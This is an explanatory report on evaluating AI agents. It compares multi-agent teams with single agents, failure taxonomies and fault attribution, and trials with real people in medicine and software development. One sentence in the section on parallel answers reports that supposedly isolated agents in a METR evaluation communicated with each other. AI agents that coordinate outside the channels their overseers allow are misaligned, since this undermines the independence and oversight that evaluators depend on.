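Agents that work in parallel may finish sooner than a single agent, so a customer in a hurry might reasonably prefer a team even if it uses more tokens and is no more accurate.

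Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies to test how much the choice of baseline matters. Five of them compared teams of agents with both a single answer and repeated answers from one agent. Of 123 comparisons in which the team beat the single answer, 53 showed no advantage over repeated answers. In most of those 53, the team's lead over the single answer was small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies set out to question the benefits of teams, so the results can't show how often teams help in general.

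One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, separates the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. Over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy averaged 67.0 per cent for a single answer, 71.5 per cent after a debate among five agents, and 74.7 per cent for a vote among the answers those five agents gave before the debate. The vote also needed less computation. The debate was 4.5 points more accurate than a single agent, but the discussion made the group about 3 points less accurate than if it had voted at the start.

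Discussion can make agents agree on a wrong answer. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with a small Llama model on multiple-choice questions, five debaters unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five separate answers. Even agents meant to work separately may not produce independent runs. In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in one evaluation had communicated.

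### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer. The questions required combining several facts. These are the average scores over four models and two sets of questions:

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Chain | Debate | Several answers and a judge |
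|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little, because Tran and Kiela found that neither approach could produce useful reasoning with so few tokens. A single agent led at 1,000 tokens and was almost level with the better teams at 10,000.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* is everything one agent can read, and *M* is the messages that a team derives from it, then:

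*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

*I* measures how much information one thing contains about another. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from, and a summary may leave some out. This inequality doesn't prove that a single agent will do better, because a real model may fail to use everything it reads. The single agent was still ahead when Tran and Kiela replaced 30 per cent of the tokens in the context with random ones, but the chain beat it when they replaced 70 per cent. They tested this with only one model.

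The budgets were upper limits, and the systems didn't have to use all of them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chain wrote about twice as much visible thinking as the single agent under the same limit. Despite this advantage, the chain scored lower than the single agent at 1,000 tokens on both sets of questions.

### Tasks on which teams help or hurt

Kim and colleagues tested tasks that require tools and many steps, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. They gave the single agent extra steps to compensate for the team's parallel work, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes as an approximate match. The results depended heavily on the task:

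| Task set | One agent | Lead agent with helpers | Peers who debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among several agents. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can examine the likely effect on operations, while a single agent has to do all of this in one sequence of searches.

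In most of the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the crafting agent's work was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

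Separate workers did worst overall, completing 37.0 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 46.6 per cent for one agent. This was a rather weak version of the arrangement, because the final agent only joined the workers' answers, without comparing them or taking a vote. Kim and colleagues also report that this arrangement amplified errors 17.2 times. That figure is an estimate of the extra work caused by errors, based on the tokens in the trajectories. The share of failed tasks rose only from 53.4 to 63.0 per cent, a relative increase of about 18 per cent.

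Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once one agent can complete about 45 per cent of the tasks, but their own results include exceptions. On office tasks, agents debating as peers did better than a single agent that already completed 62.9 per cent. On command-line tasks, using a lead agent with helpers lowered success from 34.4 to 27.8 per cent. The statistical evidence for the threshold also weakens considerably when the analysis accounts for having only six task sets. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems a better guide to whether extra agents will help.

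### Teams designed by software and by people

Some systems use a language model to choose the roles and connections in a team of agents. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six such systems against a vote among five answers from one agent. The automatically designed teams rarely did better and cost up to ten times as much. The main exception was a set of difficult mathematics problems, on which some teams improved the results of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

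In many of these systems, the agents barely worked together. In one, the GPT-5 agents agreed unanimously and immediately in over 90 per cent of cases. Another produced 14 final designs, half of which consisted only of asking the same question three times and combining the answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises checking that the agents divide or discuss the work before comparing results, because a nominally multi-agent system can behave like a single agent.

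Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a task that suits a team of agents. The system gets 30 days of share prices and several investors' trades, and must work out which investor reached a profit or loss target first or last. GPT-5 scored 57.0 per cent with a vote among five answers. The best automatically designed team scored 6 points more at nearly twice the cost, while a team the researchers designed scored 96.5 per cent at about the same cost as the vote.

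In the team of agents the researchers designed, one agent identified the structure of the problem, and pairs of agents then extracted the data and did the calculations for each investor. Ordinary code passed the work between them and chose the winner. The single agent didn't have that code, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from using several agents and how much came from the code. The result still suggests that a carefully planned division of work can be far better than an automatic one, but a company choosing a design should also test one agent that can call the same code. The researchers' design didn't help GPT-4o, which kept making errors in retrieval and calculation.

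### Fourteen failure modes

Scores alone can't tell a developer what went wrong inside a team. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a list of 14 failure modes and applied it to more than 1,600 trajectories from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building multi-agent systems:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's requirements; ignoring the assigned role; repeating finished steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
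| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking the result | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Experts developed the categories by reading about 150 trajectories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then labelled the larger collection, so most of the labels came from the model, and the 0.88 does not measure their accuracy.

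According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, the first two groups account for 79 per cent of the failures, which leaves about 21 per cent for checking. They conclude that most failures come from specification and coordination rather than from the models' limitations. The labels can't establish this, because an agent repeating a finished step is labelled "system design" even if a stronger model, like a clearer instruction, might have prevented it. Rerunning the task with only one of those changes would show whether it prevents the failure.

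The shares also depend on which frameworks and tasks are in the collection. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, wanted to turn cases of misalignment into test questions about what another agent knew. They set aside 258 of the 423 trajectories in their first inventory because the "other agent" was a program that only executed code. They read only eight of the 258 to confirm this, but the pattern suggests that many failures labeled "misalignment between agents" are problems with using a tool.

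### The collaboration tax

Sun and colleagues measured coordination more directly by using puzzles that one agent can usually solve when it has all the information. They then split the information between two copies of the same model, so that neither could find the answer alone. In a route puzzle, for example, each agent might have half of the map. The collaboration tax is the loss that results:

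tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of two copies with part of it each

The experiment tested 11 models on 32 kinds of puzzle, with 50 runs of each combination in both the single-agent and two-agent conditions. The pair could exchange up to 50 messages. The single agent got a chance to review its answer, since two agents naturally review each other's. A program scored the answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit for partly correct solutions.

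The weakest models lost about half of their single-agent score. More capable models lost less, but even the strongest lost something. Every model lost most on spatial puzzles, where one agent might count rows from the top of a map and the other from the bottom. They lost less on questions about relationships and least on puzzles that required satisfying a set of constraints.

Sun and colleagues identified four stages at which a pair can fail. Suppose one airline agent has Ines's reservation and another has the fare rules:

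1. Grounding: the agent with the rules invents a purchase time.
2. Querying: it never asks its partner for the real one.
3. Integration: the pair announces a decision without first putting the purchase time and the 24-hour rule together.
4. Re-derivation: the partner accepts the decision without working it out again.

One failure can involve several stages, and people don't always agree on which ones. When four experts labelled 100 runs, their agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.69 on a kappa-like scale.

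Sun and colleagues added a clause to the agents' instructions for each stage, such as a requirement to ask the partner for missing facts. Together, the four clauses recovered about 38 per cent of the tax, with a margin of error of 14 points. The recovery fell to 10 per cent without the clause on working the answer out again and to 18 per cent without the clause on asking, but stayed at 36 per cent without the one on integration. These figures have similar margins, so only the largest differences are informative. The results are still better evidence of cause than labels on failed runs, because the researchers changed the instructions and measured the effect.

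The tax measures the loss from splitting information between agents, not the effect of adding a second agent that can also see everything. The airline can avoid this loss if it can give one agent both the reservation and the fare rules. The tax matters when, for example, separate departments can't share their records or the material is too long for one agent to use well. Sun and colleagues tested only pairs of agents on artificial puzzles, so the loss could be quite different in larger teams or ordinary office work.

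Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a much larger loss with five copies of the small Llama model. Each agent had some facts that pointed to the wrong choice and a few private ones that pointed to the right choice. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time, but the group did so only 18.2 per cent of the time after a debate, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four choices. The group disclosed every private fact in only 6 per cent of cases, so it usually lacked some of the evidence it needed.

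### Errors during debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a taxonomy of what goes wrong when agents discuss a question. The researchers studied 3,211 failed debates among open-weight models, on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. The taxonomy sorts errors into six groups: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. Three annotators who had not seen the taxonomy described errors in their own words, and 93.4 per cent of those errors matched one of its detailed labels.

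Of the failed debates, 94.9 per cent included a failure to recover from an error, and 83.4 per cent included a problem with reaching consensus. One debate can have several labels, so these shares add up to more than 100 per cent and aren't comparable with Cemri and colleagues' 79 per cent.

The recovery figure is also less informative than it looks. A debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover. Pitre and colleagues provide a more useful comparison by labelling 500 successful debates as well:

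| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping to a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Agents made reasoning errors equally often in successful and failed debates, and 91.2 per cent of the successful debates contained at least one error. The groups that failed were much more likely to settle on an answer too soon or stick with a mistaken interpretation. Part of this difference may come from the labelling. The model that labelled the successful debates wasn't told the outcomes, while the original labels came from a search for what had gone wrong in debates known to have failed.

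Pitre and colleagues also compared different designs on the same questions, which gives better evidence of what would help. Letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions that require several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct answer that only a minority supported.

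### Finding the responsible agent and step

The agent that produces the wrong result may not be the one that caused it. Suppose the first agent in the airline's chain copies Ines's purchase time incorrectly. The second correctly calculates that more than 24 hours have passed, and the last tells her that she can't change her flight. The refusal is wrong, but the last two agents did their own jobs properly. The airline could trace the failure as follows:

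1. Start with the wrong result and read back through the trajectory to the first message that contains the error.
2. Look at what that agent had received. If its input was already wrong, keep going back. If a tool supplied the wrong value, the fault lies there and not with an agent.
3. Replace the suspect message with a correct one and let the rest of the system run again from that point, ten times.
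4. Run it ten more times from the same point with the original message, since some of these runs may succeed by chance.

If the system succeeds nine times with the correction and once without it, the message almost certainly caused the failure. If it succeeds about equally often either way, the airline should look for another error. More than one agent may need fixing, because a checker that passed the incorrect purchase time should have caught the error even though it didn't introduce it.

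This takes time, so researchers have tried giving the trajectory to a language model and asking it which agent and step were responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025) tested this on failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Their best method for finding the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and their best for finding the step was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but Pitre and colleagues still described the task as difficult in October 2026. At the 2025 accuracy, an automatic verdict can suggest where an engineer should start reading, but the engineer should replay the run before rewriting an agent's instructions.

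## Trials with real people

An engineer can replay a failed run with one message corrected, but an evaluator can't repeat a person's conversation this way because the person remembers the first one. To measure how a system affects people, an evaluator has to give it to some of them, withhold it from others and compare the results.

### Three comparisons

In the airline's invented trial, the agent completed 60 of 100 cases with real people. The airline can't decide from that figure alone whether to keep the agent, because the same people might have completed 50 cases on the website, or 70. A full trial has three conditions. The system alone gets each complete case in one message, one group of people works with the system, and another group works without it, using whatever they normally would.

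| Comparison | What it tells the airline |
|---|---|
| People with the agent and people without it | Whether offering the agent helps customers |
| The agent alone and people with the agent | How much accuracy the conversation costs or adds |
| The agent alone and people without it | How much customers could gain if the conversation cost nothing |

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists all three as common designs for medical trials. Many studies leave one out. For instance, the τ-bench study with 451 people gave everyone the agent, so it can't show whether they would have done better without it.

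Evaluators can sometimes estimate the results of a condition that a trial didn't include. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared clinicians who had AI advice with clinicians who had none. It then estimated how good the decisions would have been if clinicians had always followed the AI, using the unaided clinicians' decisions that happened to match the AI's advice. If that estimate is higher than the aided clinicians' actual score, the aided clinicians must have rejected some good advice.

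### A medical trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) made all three comparisons in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed which of five courses of action was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

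The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use any source they would use at home, and most used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants read up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also tested each model without participants, giving it every scenario 60 times.

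| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

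The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People using the models named one in only about a third of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of at most about 48 per cent.

The researchers found no significant difference between the control group and the users of any model in choosing a course of action. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on this difference is about 5.6 points, so the trial could have missed a benefit or harm of several points. In their plain-language summary, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming the condition, but not for deciding what to do, where the chatbots made no measurable difference.

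The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between 94.9 and 34.5 per cent. An answer counted as correct if any one of its conditions was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalised. This favoured long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one option. On that measure, the models alone averaged 56.3 per cent, about 12 points or more above the people using them.

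### Where the right answer got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, although they could name one in over 90 per cent of cases when given the whole scenario. The rate fell by an average of about 26 percentage points in the conversation itself, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the person's final answer.

Much of the loss in conversation came from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. One response focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were incidental to the case. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding on the brain in very similar words, the model's advice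 was to seek emergency care for one and to lie down in a dark room for the other.

The loss after the conversation arose instead because people were only slightly better than chance at picking the relevant conditions from the model's suggestions. A model typically suggested about two conditions. Overall, 34 per cent of the suggested conditions were relevant, compared with 38.7 per cent of those in people's final answers. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of conversations, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average.

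The two losses need different fixes. A model that asks about missing symptoms could reduce the loss in conversation, but a user who then receives several possibilities without clear guidance may still choose the wrong one.

### What exams and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues tested two ways to predict these failures without recruiting anyone. The first used 236 questions from MedQA, the medical exam benchmark, about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually reached the human pass mark of 60 per cent, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded.

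The researchers also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patients, in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 57.3 per cent, much better than people did. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one.

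Scenarios that are easy for simulated patients should at least be easy for people. The researchers checked this by fitting a line to the two sets of scores for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people. The slopes ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 for the course of action and from −0.17 to −0.01 for naming conditions. Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios and has a wide margin of error, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But a developer who relied on the simulation would have had little idea which patients were at risk.

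### Old models and made-up patients

The main objection is that the trial is out of date. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are far weaker than the ones people use now. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they don't know whether people will do better with them.

More medical knowledge could hardly have helped with naming conditions, since the models alone already did this correctly in 94.9 per cent of cases. It could have helped with choosing the right action, because Llama 3 chose correctly less than half the time even with the full scenario, and users who followed its advice would often have been wrong. A newer model might also be better at asking questions and giving one clear recommendation, both of which were lacking in the conversations.

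The other objection, which The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) also raises, is that the scenarios were made up. A participant who reads about a headache can't say whether it gets worse lying down unless the text mentions it, and someone paid £2.25 has less reason to read a long reply carefully than someone in pain. But the control group was role-playing too, so role-play could explain why the chatbot users did worse at naming conditions only if it hurt their performance more than that of people searching the web. That is possible, because a chatbot depends on the user's answers to its questions.

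Experts can also fail to benefit from AI. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which AI did not help radiologists read chest X-rays, and another in which a language model helped physicians only slightly with diagnosis. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 participants. Students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of answers, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without it. For granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 per cent and zero.

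The students differed from Bean's participants in two ways that probably matter. They had enough training to know which findings to report and to judge the model's suggestions. They also had at least one case that none of them could solve unaided, whereas Bean and colleagues deliberately chose common conditions that people may recognise for themselves. A language model can therefore help people a great deal, but an evaluator has to test it with the kind of people who will use it, on cases as hard as the ones those people will face.

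Repeating Bean's trial with a current model would show how much of the failure remains. This would be easy to arrange because the scenarios are public, but newer models may have seen them in training, so it would be better to have doctors write new ones.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Speed is harder to judge than a diagnosis, because a person does a task only once and has to guess how long it would have taken without AI. METR's 2025 trial measured both actual speed and the accuracy of such guesses. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

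Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster. METR (2026) puts the average overestimate at 40 percentage points. A company that relied only on its developers' reports would have wrongly concluded that AI was saving time.

The tools date from the first half of 2025. METR began a second trial that August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe why they no longer trust the method. These are the raw estimates:

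| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a time saving of 6 per cent over the whole second trial, and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

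Both of METR's new estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they are too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do such work without AI.

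Leaving out a few tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. All nine tasks take 36 hours without AI and 18 with it. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the trial shows no effect.

Some developers also ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long any one task took. Another developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

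### Where the estimate stands now

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it calls its own data very weak evidence of how much. It has since tried other methods, and their results differ enormously.

In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The developer with the 20-hour task might never have done it by hand, in which case AI didn't save 18 hours. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the earlier developers had misjudged their own speed.

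METR (2026) also had a language model read 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. These figures cover only work that people had chosen to give an agent, and they depend on the model's guess at how long that work would have taken without AI.

The newest evidence comes from *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot with much better models. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task, so participants couldn't skew the result by withholding tasks that suit AI. Because the pilot compares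 two models, it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

It does show that a model's age can greatly affect people's results, at least in technical work where participants can measure success by running the program. A patient at home cannot test a chatbot's advice this way.

METR has also estimated how much AI speeds up a whole company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. This is weak evidence of how much time AI saves an individual developer on a task, because a laboratory can also speed up by choosing better experiments.

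The 19 per cent slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, so it shouldn't guide a purchase today. The finding that people misjudge their own speed has held up better, since no later trial has shown their guesses improving.

### Watching people use agents

A trial can measure a loss without explaining it, so usability researchers watch people work to find the reason. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) had 31 people think aloud while trying two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, and also interviewed them.

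To choose realistic tasks, the researchers first reviewed how companies advertised 102 agent products. The advertised uses fell into three categories: operating other software on the user's behalf, creating something such as a website or a slide deck, and analysing information to support a decision. Participants attempted tasks from each category.

The tasks were deliberately simple, and participants generally completed them and were impressed. They still ran into five obstacles. The airline examples in this table are invented:

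| Obstacle | How it might look at the airline |
|---|---|
| The agent's abilities don't match what the user expects | Ines asks it to hold a seat overnight, which it can't do |
| The agent expects trust that it hasn't earned | It asks for her card number before showing her the fare |
| The agent doesn't adapt to how the user likes to work | She wants to compare three flights, and it books the first |
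| The agent communicates too much | The request for her YES comes at the end of a long message |
| The agent doesn't recognise its own limits | It keeps searching a broken fare page instead of telling her |

Every one of these can occur in a run that a grader passes.

With 31 participants and no control group, the study can't show how common each obstacle is or whether people would have been quicker without an agent. Both products have also had more than a year to improve since the study appeared in September 2025. Small studies are still useful for finding design faults, because a designer who watches three people miss the same button knows what to fix. The airline could run a dozen such sessions before its trial and fix the obvious faults, so that it doesn't need several hundred participants to discover that nobody reads to the end of the message.

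### Whom to recruit and what to ask them to do

Bean and colleagues used Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and balanced each group to resemble the UK population. That sample suits a chatbot for the general public, but an airline should recruit from its own customers, including those who dislike chat assistants. METR found that the keenest users may refuse to join a trial in which they could lose the tool, so they can be underrepresented too. Evaluators should record who declines and why.

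Assigned tasks have a known correct answer, and everyone in the trial can do the same ones. But participants are told what the problem is, which is often the hardest thing for a real customer to explain. People with real tasks have to explain the problem themselves, but each task happens only once and may have no answer key. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed patients who were already using language models for their own health questions. It collected the conversations, the patients' reasons for asking and, where a patient also saw a doctor, an account of what the two discussed. Such records show what people ask, and evaluators can use them to write better assigned tasks.

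It also matters whether participants do the work or only describe it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), beginners with either a language model or only the internet physically carried out five laboratory tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The airline's participants should likewise change a booking in a test database instead of telling a researcher what they would do.

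Choosing which result to measure involves a compromise. According to the healthcare primer, a result such as the death rate matters most to patients but has many causes besides the language model. A result that the model affects more directly, such as the right choice of care, is easier to attribute to it. For the airline, the agent affects whether a booking is correct directly enough to measure, and a correct booking is also what the customer wants.

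### Randomisation

If customers choose whether to use the agent, those with easy requests may prefer it, making the agent look better than it is. Ratings from a deployed product have the same problem. Random assignment removes the problem, but the evaluator still has to choose what to assign.

METR assigned each task to be done with or without AI, so each developer worked in both conditions. This design needs fewer people, because a fast developer is fast in both conditions. It works badly if people hold back tasks or if what they learn in one condition helps them in the other. Bean and colleagues instead assigned each person to a single group. METR is considering this design too, but expects it to drive away even more of the developers who don't want to work without AI.

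The airline should assign each customer to either the agent or the website, since a customer who has seen the agent explain the 24-hour rule will remember it on the website. It should also keep everyone in the analysis and count those who give up as failures. Otherwise, an agent that makes the most confused customers give up will seem to do well because only the rest are counted. In Bean's trial, 101 people dropped out after assignment, in similar numbers from each group, so the dropouts are unlikely to have changed the result.

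A trial needs a separate rule for technical failures. Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants because a model had failed to respond in time, which is reasonable in a study of how people use a working chatbot. An airline testing its own chatbot should count such failures, because its customers will face the same delays.

The airline should publish or at least file its plan before the trial starts, including the main outcome it will measure and how it will treat dropouts. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever measure favours the agent.

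### How many people

Suppose customers get the correct booking 60 per cent of the time on the website, and the airline would adopt the agent if it raised this to 70. The usual formula for the number of answers needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The airline's figures give:

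*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 = 353

If each person does two cases, the airline needs fewer people but more answers, because someone who struggles with one case will probably struggle with the other. The number of answers needed rises by a factor of 1 + *r*, where *r* is the correlation between a person's two results. With a correlation of 0.2, the airline needs 424 answers, or 212 people, in each group. If 7 per cent drop out, as in Bean's trial, it should recruit about 228 per group, or 456 in all.

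To detect an improvement of only five points, the airline would need about 1,470 answers per group before these adjustments. Before recruiting anyone, it makes sense to decide how small an improvement would still be worth paying for.

Adding participants can't make up for testing too few cases, just as repeating runs can't. Bean's 2,400 answers came from only ten scenarios, whereas the airline could give its participants 100 different cases at no extra cost.

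### What to record

The two losses in Bean's trial are visible only because the researchers kept the conversations as well as the final answers. The airline should keep these records for every participant:

- The exact model, its instructions and tools, and the full conversation with the time of each message.
- Whether the agent stated the correct decision and price at any point.
- What the customer believed at the end, in answer to a question such as "Which day are you flying, and what did you pay?"
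- The final booking in the database.
- Time spent reading, typing and waiting, with any work on other things recorded separately.
- For the group without the agent, which pages or other help they used.

The conversation will show whether the agent asked for the purchase time. If the agent stated the price correctly but the customer thinks the change was free, the agent presented the answer poorly. If the customer says Saturday but the database has Friday, the customer, like Ines, closed the window without typing YES.

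## User effort and user satisfaction

The completion rate counts a correct booking the same whether it took the customer two minutes or twenty. An airline that also records customers' time still has to decide how much their effort should count against a good result. It can set that weight itself or estimate it from customers' ratings.

### PARADISE: weights from ratings

Designers of telephone systems that gave out train times had this problem in the 1990s. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a formula that predicts a user's satisfaction from the success of the task minus the costs of the conversation:

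performance = α × N(κ) − Σ *w*ᵢ × N(*c*ᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures how well the facts the system ended up with, such as the departure city and time, match the ones the user wanted, after allowing for matches by chance. Each *c*ᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number spent on repairing misunderstandings. N standardises a measure by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts seconds, utterances and success on one scale. The weights α and *w*ᵢ come from data:

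1. People do set tasks with the system, and the evaluator records the success and costs of each conversation.
2. Each person fills in a satisfaction questionnaire.
3. A linear regression finds the weights that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the questionnaire scores.

If the airline's regression gives a weight of 0.5 to success, 0.4 to corrections and 0.1 to conversation length, its customers seem to mind correcting the agent far more than having a long conversation. The designer should therefore work on misunderstandings first.

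The method's weakness is that errors in the ratings distort the weights. If many customers like Ines give a six because they wrongly believe they are flying on Saturday, many satisfied customers will have the wrong booking. The regression will then produce a lower α, and the airline could conclude that correct bookings hardly matter. Evaluators now use the method much less, but the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) attributes this to a different problem, that modern chatbots are too complex for it.

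### Quality minus cost

Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, keep the idea of subtracting cost from success, but they fix the weights in advance. This lets them check whether ratings agree with the result. They define the productivity of a session as:

productivity = z(quality) − z(cost)

cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × agent's tokens

The z stands for the same standardisation as N, calculated separately for each task. Quality is a score from 1 to 5 that a language model gives the finished product using a rubric. The agent's tokens count half because reading is usually faster than writing.

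Suppose travel plans have an average quality of 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and an average cost of 8,000 with a standard deviation of 5,000. Two people each get a plan that scores 4:

| | Short session | Long session |
|---|---|---|
| User's tokens | 300 | 3,000 |
| Agent's tokens | 1,400 | 30,000 |
| Cost | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| z(quality) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z(cost) | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Productivity | 1.9 | −1.5 |

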